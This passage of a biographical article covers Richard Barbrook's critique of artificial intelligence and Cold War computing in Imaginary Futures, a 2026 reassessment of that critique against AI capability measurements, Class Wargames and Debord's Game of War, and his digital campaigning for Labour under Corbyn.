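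Barbrook also argues that when people describe a computer as "thinking", they can discount the hard work of designing, building, programming and operating it. This is a version of what Marx called commodity fetishism, the habit of treating goods as if they had powers of their own and forgetting who made them. Barbrook finds the same habit in Turing's imitation game, in which a computer counts as thinking if an observer cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He objects that this leaves out the programmers who wrote the computer's replies.

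Computers also threatened office jobs. By the mid-1950s a few engineers with a mainframe could do the work of a roomful of tabulator operators, and Simon expected companies eventually to do without most of their clerks, technicians and managers. Barbrook thinks the promise of artificial intelligence allowed IBM to appeal both to workers, who could look forward to robot servants, and to employers, who would get staff that never went on strike.

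He goes further when he calls artificial intelligence "a contradiction in terms". He says people discovered this once they had their own computers and saw how limited the machines were. The contradiction does not follow from his argument about labour, because the fact that people built a machine is relevant to who should get the credit and the wages, but is not evidence of what the machine can or cannot do.

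### Cybernetic communism and the information society

Soviet officials first condemned cybernetics as a capitalist philosophy. After Stalin's death in 1953, reformers led by Axel Berg adopted it as a way to fix central planning. Stalin's planners had set targets and punished managers who missed them, so the planners learned little about what people needed, and the economy produced too much of some things and too little of others. The reformers wanted to put computers in every factory, office and shop and link them in a "Unified Information Network" so that producers and consumers could continually adjust the plan.

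To explain the problem to Sheffield, Barbrook said that young people in the Soviet bloc had wanted white flares because of ABBA, but by the time the factories responded, punk had arrived and everyone wanted tight black jeans. With a network, the shop's sales figures would have reached the factory at once. In 1961 the Communist Party adopted the goal of spreading computers through the whole economy, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised that most of his listeners would live to see communism. Barbrook had alluded to this cybernetic communism in the title of "Cyber-Communism".

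It alarmed John F. Ford, a CIA analyst, who warned of a "cybernetics gap" between the superpowers. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, recruited the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider in 1962 to develop computer networks, and in 1969 connected the first four sites of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. But Barbrook thinks that America also needed a vision of the future to compete with the communist one. He told Sheffield that the Soviet Union could admit to being poorer and less democratic and still present itself as the "beta version" of communism, but that it was harder to say what came after the consumer society.

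In Barbrook's account, the Commission on the Year 2000, which Daniel Bell chaired from 1964 to 1968, expected more from networks than from artificial intelligence. Its 42 members came mostly from elite universities. Two of its contributors, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 likely inventions, including weather control and programmed dreams, but left out "true" artificial intelligence as too distant. The commission predicted that most Americans would be able to use online libraries and shops within a decade.

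It combined this forecast with Marshall McLuhan's theory, from *Understanding Media* (1964), that each new medium creates a new kind of society, and that the next would be the "global village". Barbrook distinguishes McLuhan, a devout Catholic with private doubts about technology, from "McLuhanism", the optimistic doctrine that others drew from his books. McLuhanism suited Bell's circle because it promised the peace and plenty of communism without class struggle, and with America already in the lead.

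Barbrook infers much of the link between Ford's warnings and Bell's commission from their timing, although the two superpowers certainly competed over computing. He also calls Kahn and Wiener's work a US government report, but the commission was set up by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society. In the podcast he says that the CIA was among those who told McLuhan about cybernetic communism. The book instead traces McLuhan's interest in computers to a copy of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* that someone gave him.

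The Soviet network was never built because party leaders feared it might weaken the party's authority. One reformer remembered a senior official asking him where the party's "leading role" was in his machine. Licklider encouraged his researchers to share their work freely, as academics do. Barbrook concludes that the American military had paid for cybernetic communism, and so presents the joke of "Cyber-Communism" as history. He writes that the network's builders "hard-wired" the academic gift economy into its design. Barker complains that Barbrook uses this word instead of explaining whether Licklider and his colleagues did this deliberately or by accident.

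### Award and reviews

In 2008 the Media Ecology Association, a society of scholars who work in McLuhan's tradition, gave *Imaginary Futures* its Marshall McLuhan Award for the year's outstanding book, even though Barbrook had criticised McLuhan's followers. On Pluto Press's page for the book, the writer Douglas Rushkoff calls it "passionate and persuasive scholarship". Barbrook thanks both Rushkoff and Barker in the acknowledgements, so neither was a complete outsider.

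Barker nevertheless made the most serious criticism, that Barbrook had overstated the influence of intellectuals, who may have been no more than "useful idiots" for people with real power. When business and government turned against high public spending in the 1970s, they dropped the progressive parts of Bell's programme and kept the rhetoric. Barbrook himself told Sheffield that the fantasies have to "come first to get the funding", but told Schneider that ideology is an "epiphenomenon", a by-product of economic life. If the second statement is right, *Imaginary Futures* greatly exaggerates the influence of Bell and Rostow.

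Workers' Liberty, a British Trotskyist group, accepted most of the book's history but disliked its politics. Barbrook calls Bell, Rostow and their allies the "Cold War Left" and describes them as former Trotskyists who had grown up. The group's reviewer replied that of the book's three main thinkers, only James Burnham, who wrote about the rise of a managerial class, had ever been a Trotskyist. The reviewer seems to be right, though a Trotskyist has an obvious reason to care about the point. Barbrook refers to Bell's "Trotskyist youth", but Bell called himself a lifelong Menshevik, after the moderate wing of Russian socialism.

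The same reviewer found the last chapter rushed because it covers thirty years, and doubted that the gift economy pointed beyond capitalism, since companies were already selling open source software. Barbrook partly concedes the second point in the book, admitting that cybernetic communism is "quite compatible with dotcom capitalism". In extracts on openDemocracy, he calls the internet "a useful tool not a redemptive technology".

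Iain Boal reviewed the book for *Mute* alongside Fred Turner's history of the counterculture and computing. The introduction to his review, which Rhizome reposted, includes a reminder that earlier technologies also stirred up fantasies and fears. Barbrook would agree, since he starts his history in 1851. But if steam engines had the same effect, military secrecy can explain only part of the appeal of thinking machines.

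### Later remarks on AI

Barbrook kept to his position in the following years. He warned an audience at Warwick in 2011 against "being re-sold the same futures again and again", according to Chris Baraniuk's report, *Imaginary Futures*. He wrote *Lost Dreams of the American Future* (2014) for the fair's fiftieth anniversary, first published in the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. In it, he expressed surprise that some scientists still believed in "the imminent arrival of artificial intelligence".

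In the same essay he describes the internet as "first and foremost a Cold War weapons system", and traces it to a plan for communications that could survive a nuclear attack. Yet he told Sheffield that he had written *Imaginary Futures* because he doubted this story, and in the book he says that military uses were never Licklider's main purpose. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about the extent of American surveillance probably explain the change of emphasis, but the two accounts are inconsistent.

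In his most recent known comment on AI, from 2023, he told Schneider that app development had become "just another job", and that crypto and AI were now the area where "the Californian Ideology reproduces itself again", with the old mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs. He also said in the interview that self-driving cars were remote from the Californian Ideology, because only a big corporation could afford the computing power. The largest AI models also need enormous computing power, so by that reasoning they should be remote from it too. He could answer that corporations take over after enthusiasts have done the early research, a pattern he also describes to Schneider. He does not appear to have published anything on language models, AI risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend).

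### The argument in 2026

In 2004 Barbrook wrote that machines were "still incapable of 'thinking'" and that their users were well aware "that they're dumb". Three years later, in *Imaginary futures*, an essay for openDemocracy, he wrote that artificial intelligence was still said to be "only a couple of decades away", as it had been in the 1960s. He took this as a reason to doubt that it would ever come.

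That part of his case is now out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's own tasks, which are mostly software, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

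Such tests measure what a machine can do, not whether it is conscious. Barbrook uses "intelligent", "conscious" and "sentient" almost interchangeably, so he could still be right about sentience. But Simon's 1960 forecast was about solving problems and handling information, and it was wrong mainly in being several decades early. Barbrook also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machine intelligence to overtake biological intelligence in the 2020s, at least in hardware. Barbrook cited this as an example of a stale promise, but it now looks much more accurate than his own scepticism.

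His other claim, that forecasts serve the people who pay for them, does not depend on AI failing. In his own example from 1939, General Motors predicted a country of motorists, and the prediction came true, but it was still an advertisement for General Motors. A company that raises money by promising thinking machines may also be both self-interested and correct. Because the claim fits any outcome, readers can use it to ask who benefits from a forecast, but not to decide whether to believe it.

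Wiener's warnings about machines have aged better than Barbrook's use of them. Barbrook reports Wiener's warnings that people might lose control of their machines, like characters in the *Thousand and One Nights* who cannot command their jinn, and that anyone who competes with an automatic machine must accept the economic conditions of slave labour. In the book these warnings serve mainly to discredit the promoters of artificial intelligence, although Wiener was worried because he thought the machines might work.

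## Political games, the Labour Party and his present role, from 2007

After moving from Westminster's media school to its department of politics and international relations in 2007, Barbrook planned to write a book about Guy Debord, the leader of the Situationists. He told VICE that he had started reading Debord in 1976, after someone at a Sex Pistols concert recommended the Situationists, and that he enjoyed knowing about a thinker his teachers had never heard of. He told Times Higher Education that, after planning the book, he discovered Debord had invented a war game, and playing it became his way of talking about Situationist ideas.

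That year he and several artists, academics and programmers founded Class Wargames, a London group that plays the game in public. According to Rampen (2017) in the *New Statesman*, they reconstructed the board from the rule booklet and photographs of an original that no longer existed. They first performed with it at the fringe of the London Games Festival in October 2007. The group's list of performances also includes the Victoria and Albert Museum, the Hermitage in St Petersburg, a university in Rio de Janeiro and a gallery in Irkutsk. Eaton reports that the players in Russia included Voina, the street-art group from which Pussy Riot emerged.

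### How The Game of War works

Two sides, North and South, face each other on a board of 500 squares. Each has nine infantry pieces, four cavalry, two artillery and two generals. Each half of the board contains two arsenals, three fortresses and a mountain range with one pass through it. In a turn, a side may move up to five pieces and make one attack. Pieces on foot can move one square and those on horseback two.

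The game has no dice. Players settle an attack by adding up the strength of all the pieces on each side that can reach the contested square. If the defence is equal or stronger, the defending piece stays. If the attack is stronger by one point, the defender has to retreat the piece on the next turn or lose it. If the attack is stronger by two or more, the piece comes off the board at once. Infantry and artillery are better at defending, cavalry is better at charging, and a fortress or the pass gives its defenders extra points.

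The game is unusual in its treatment of supply. Lines of communication run from the arsenals in straight lines and diagonals, and the generals can relay them around corners. A fighting piece that loses contact with this network cannot move or fight, and any attack destroys it automatically. One well-placed piece can paralyse several others, so players spend much of the game trying to block the enemy's lines without exposing their own. A side wins by capturing both of its opponent's arsenals.

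Barbrook told VICE that Debord made the game because General de Gaulle had beaten the revolutionaries of May 1968, who needed training in strategy and tactics more than they needed another ideology. This is doubtful, since Debord had patented the game in 1965, though the defeat may explain why he returned to it and published it in 1977.

The case for playing the game does not depend on the date. Officers rehearse on maps and in manoeuvres because they cannot start a war to learn how to fight one, and Barbrook thinks political activists are in much the same position. The game forces players to think about the whole board and give up an attractive attack that would leave their pieces cut off. But both sides can see everything and chance plays no part, so it is much less useful as practice for situations in which nobody knows what the other side has or will do, which includes most of politics.

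### The book and the classroom

Barbrook finally published his book in 2014 as *Class Wargames: Ludic Subversion Against Spectacular Capitalism*. "Ludic" means playful, and "spectacular" refers to the Situationists' complaint about a society of spectators. The publisher, Minor Compositions, begins its summary by raising the obvious objection that the left should have no interest in "militarist fantasies".

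Barbrook argues that the left needs strategic skill and that everyone in a movement should have it. The book's three parts, "The Art of War", "The Skilful General" and "The Workers' Militia", move from avant-garde art to the talents of commanders, and then to a movement whose ordinary members can think like commanders. He lists among the group's aims creating a place where "lefties can meet & play with each other" and training militants for "the cybernetic communist revolution to come". The second aim is written in the half-joking style of "Cyber-Communism".

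The group adapted other games for the same purpose. It used a set of Napoleonic rules to replay the Haitian Revolution. In *Reds versus Reds*, set near Kazan in 1918, a Bolshevik army with Leon Trotsky among its figurines fights an army of Social Democrats, so socialist players have to fight other socialists whichever side they take.

Barbrook had made the same demand for participation in radio, and here he applies it to military knowledge instead of transmitters. The Game of War fits this demand awkwardly because its infantry always obey, while the members of a self-managed movement argue, get tired and go home, as the volunteers at the Italian radio stations did. Class Wargames partly addresses this by having people play in teams, whose members must at least agree on a move.

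Barbrook and Fabian Tompsett, another member of the group, also taught a module called Political Simulations & Gaming on Westminster's politics degree, according to Class Wargames. In one exercise, students replayed the negotiations that followed the 2010 British election, when no party had a majority and the Liberal Democrats joined a Conservative-led coalition. Barbrook concluded that the Liberal Democrats had been in a strong position and could have won proportional representation without a referendum. He told VICE that the civil service had rehearsed a hung parliament before the election but the Liberal Democrats had not, so officials were able to panic them into signing.

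He told Times Higher Education that such games correct the habit of assuming that past events were inevitable. That is a sensible use for them, but the coalition exercise is weak evidence about 2010. Labour and the Liberal Democrats together were short of a majority, which limited how far the Liberal Democrats could play Labour and the Conservatives off against each other. In a classroom version, the lecturer's rules can make that limit look weaker or stronger.

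### The Digital Democracy Manifesto

Barbrook had stayed in the Labour Party throughout Tony Blair's leadership, to the disgust of some friends on the left. He reasoned that any new party that grew large enough to matter would have the same problems as Labour, and cited Syriza, which had replaced the older socialist party in Greece, as an example. He then took part in the campaign that helped Jeremy Corbyn, a left-wing backbencher he had known for years, become leader in 2015.

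When Corbyn had to defend the leadership in August 2016, his campaign published a Digital Democracy Manifesto. Eaton, who calls it Labour's, names three of its proposals:

- co-operative ownership of digital platforms
- a "digital citizen passport", which was to be a voluntary form of online identity
- high-speed broadband for everyone

The manifesto also promised a digital bill of rights. Some accounts say Barbrook wrote it, but it is safer to say he helped write it. Of two journalists who interviewed him, Eaton says he co-authored it and Rampen says he was "helping to write" it.

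Cybersalon, the London forum he had helped to found in the 1990s, had been preparing much of it and was by then campaigning for an internet bill of rights. In *Digital Citizenship*, an essay he sent to Nettime, Barbrook (2015) defined citizenship by the legal protection of human rights as well as by the right to vote. Drakopoulou, Grossman and Moore (2016) made Cybersalon's case more fully in *The campaign for digital citizenship*. They objected that British and American proposals for regulating the internet treated people as consumers and put commercial and security interests before individual rights.

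The broadband proposal was older still, since he and Cameron had asked in 1995 for a fibre-optic line to every home. Labour went further at the 2019 general election by promising free full-fibre broadband, though there is no sign that Barbrook was involved in that pledge.

He has since sounded less sure about co-operatives. He told Schneider in 2023 that friends who worked on Linux, the free operating system, thought it would have fallen apart as a pure co-operative and worked better with someone in the background who had a dictator's power but seldom used it. Anyone proposing a co-operatively owned platform would need to address this objection.

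### CorbynRun

In the spring of 2017 the Conservative government called an early election. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, a left-wing candidate for the French presidency, had just used a computer game in his campaign, and Barbrook suggested that Labour should have one too. He later told Schneider that John McDonnell, the shadow chancellor, had asked Class Wargames to help. Both accounts may be true, as the two men had been in touch since the 1980s, when McDonnell found Greater London Council money for Spectrum Radio's licence bid.

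The result was CorbynRun, a simple phone game in which a cartoon Corbyn dodges Conservative ministers and shakes money out of tax-dodging bankers to pay for Labour's programme. Eaton writes that Barbrook "developed" it, while the Class Wargames page says James Moulding created it. According to an older version of that page, Moulding had been Barbrook's student and designed a board game, *Imperialism in Space*, on his module. Barbrook usually says that he helped.

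CorbynRun was not part of Labour's official campaign. Barbrook told Schneider that its makers belonged to "the provisional wing" of the campaign, and claimed that party officials wanted Labour to lose so they could get rid of Corbyn. By his count, the game had more than 1.6 million impressions. An impression normally means only that something appeared on a screen, so there were probably far fewer players. Nobody has shown that the game changed any votes. Labour lost the election but did far better than most people expected, and the Conservatives lost their majority. Barbrook told Eaton that the game was "the most successful thing I've ever done".

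He went to Labour's conference that September partly to launch Games for the Many, a website for pro-Corbyn games. It had an improved CorbynRun and plans for a game to help with canvassing, which had the working title "Tinder for Canvassers". From the end of the year he worked for the party as a digital democracy and games strategist.

### Rehearsing for government

At the same conference, McDonnell announced that his economic team was using war games to prepare for office. "What if there's a run on the pound?" he asked, meaning a rush by investors to sell the currency. People online soon found the Class Wargames site, which had a film about Debord's game. McDonnell had appeared in the film when he was a backbencher. The narrator talks about dying in the "victorious proletarian uprising" and calls the table where Debord played against his wife "an erogenous zone".

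Rampen treated all this with some amusement. Rod Dickinson, an artist and one of the group's first players, told her that the film was partly a pastiche, and Barbrook called the whole site "an art project". Dickinson also predicted that Labour activists who tried The Game of War would be "very, very bored". Barbrook was easy to mock because he was offering people who hoped to run the Treasury the same skills he had used for years to write about revolution with jokes mixed in.

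His proposal for McDonnell's team was much more conventional. Participants would sit around a table and decide how to respond to a series of events. Each decision would have consequences, and outside experts such as former Bank of England officials would attend. Barbrook wanted the entire shadow cabinet to play. In January 2018 he said that he and his colleagues had created a game for the shadow Treasury team about its first 100 days in office, with a run on the pound as one scenario. This is ordinary contingency planning, and he was right that a party expecting hostile markets had good reason to do it.

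Whether anyone important ever played is less clear. In 2023 Barbrook told Schneider that the Labour leadership would not take part in role-playing exercises to prepare for government, because they "couldn't get their heads into gaming as planning". He had wanted to make them decide whether to send British troops into combat, for example if the Kurds of Rojava in northern Syria asked for urgent help. That choice would have been painful for Corbyn, a lifelong peace campaigner, which made it a good test. Most likely the Treasury game existed and had McDonnell's support, but the wider leadership never adopted the method. Labour lost heavily in December 2019, so no government ever used the preparations.

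Ordinary party members were more willing. At The World Transformed, a left-wing festival held alongside the Labour conference, they played a large role-playing game about a Labour government in the 1980s. Barbrook said a game about a future Corbyn government would have been "a hostage to fortune". Seven Labour factions (two hard left, three soft left and two on the right) tried to pass their policies against opposition from the Conservatives, the press and the "deep state", meaning officials and security services working against the government. The factions passed nothing in the second round, but then they began meeting before each vote and were passing everything by the end.

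Barbrook encouraged people to play factions they disliked, hoping they would learn to compromise. But one right-wing faction boasted that it had won by making deals with the deep state. He called this "a lesson for Labour". It also shows that the rules rewarded betrayal as well as co-operation, at least for some players.

### Present role

Barbrook's current position at Westminster is uncertain. Times Higher Education called him a senior lecturer in January 2018, as did the notes to a 21 March 2023 podcast about Barbrook and Cameron's essay, which seem to be the latest dated source for the title. The older Class Wargames biography opens with his university post, but the version online in June 2026 omits it, while still giving Dickinson's lectureship in Bristol. At about 70 he has probably retired, but there seems to have been no public announcement.

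The University of Westminster's *Emeritus Professors* did not list him in November 2025. His absence is weak evidence either way, because the titles last three years and the university gives its emeritus fellowships to people who held senior posts such as principal lecturer, a rank above his.

He remains a trustee of Cybersalon and an active member of Class Wargames. In 2018 he told Eaton that he was writing a book about digital rights and another on what Labour could learn from Machiavelli. Neither appears to have been published. He told Schneider that long COVID had kept him from reading as much as usual since 2020, which may be part of the reason.

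Class Wargames has continued to run games, taking CorbynRun and Debord's The Game of War to an event in east London in May 2023. Barbrook (2025) invited people to refight the Battle of Britain at the MayDay Rooms in Fleet Street in June 2025, and later that year Class Wargames advertised a session at the Games Transformed festival and a game about the suffragettes. In *The Harsh Rules of the Game*, Barbrook (2026) announced another evening of The Game of War at the MayDay Rooms on 30 January 2026, with free entry for anyone who brought their own food and drink.
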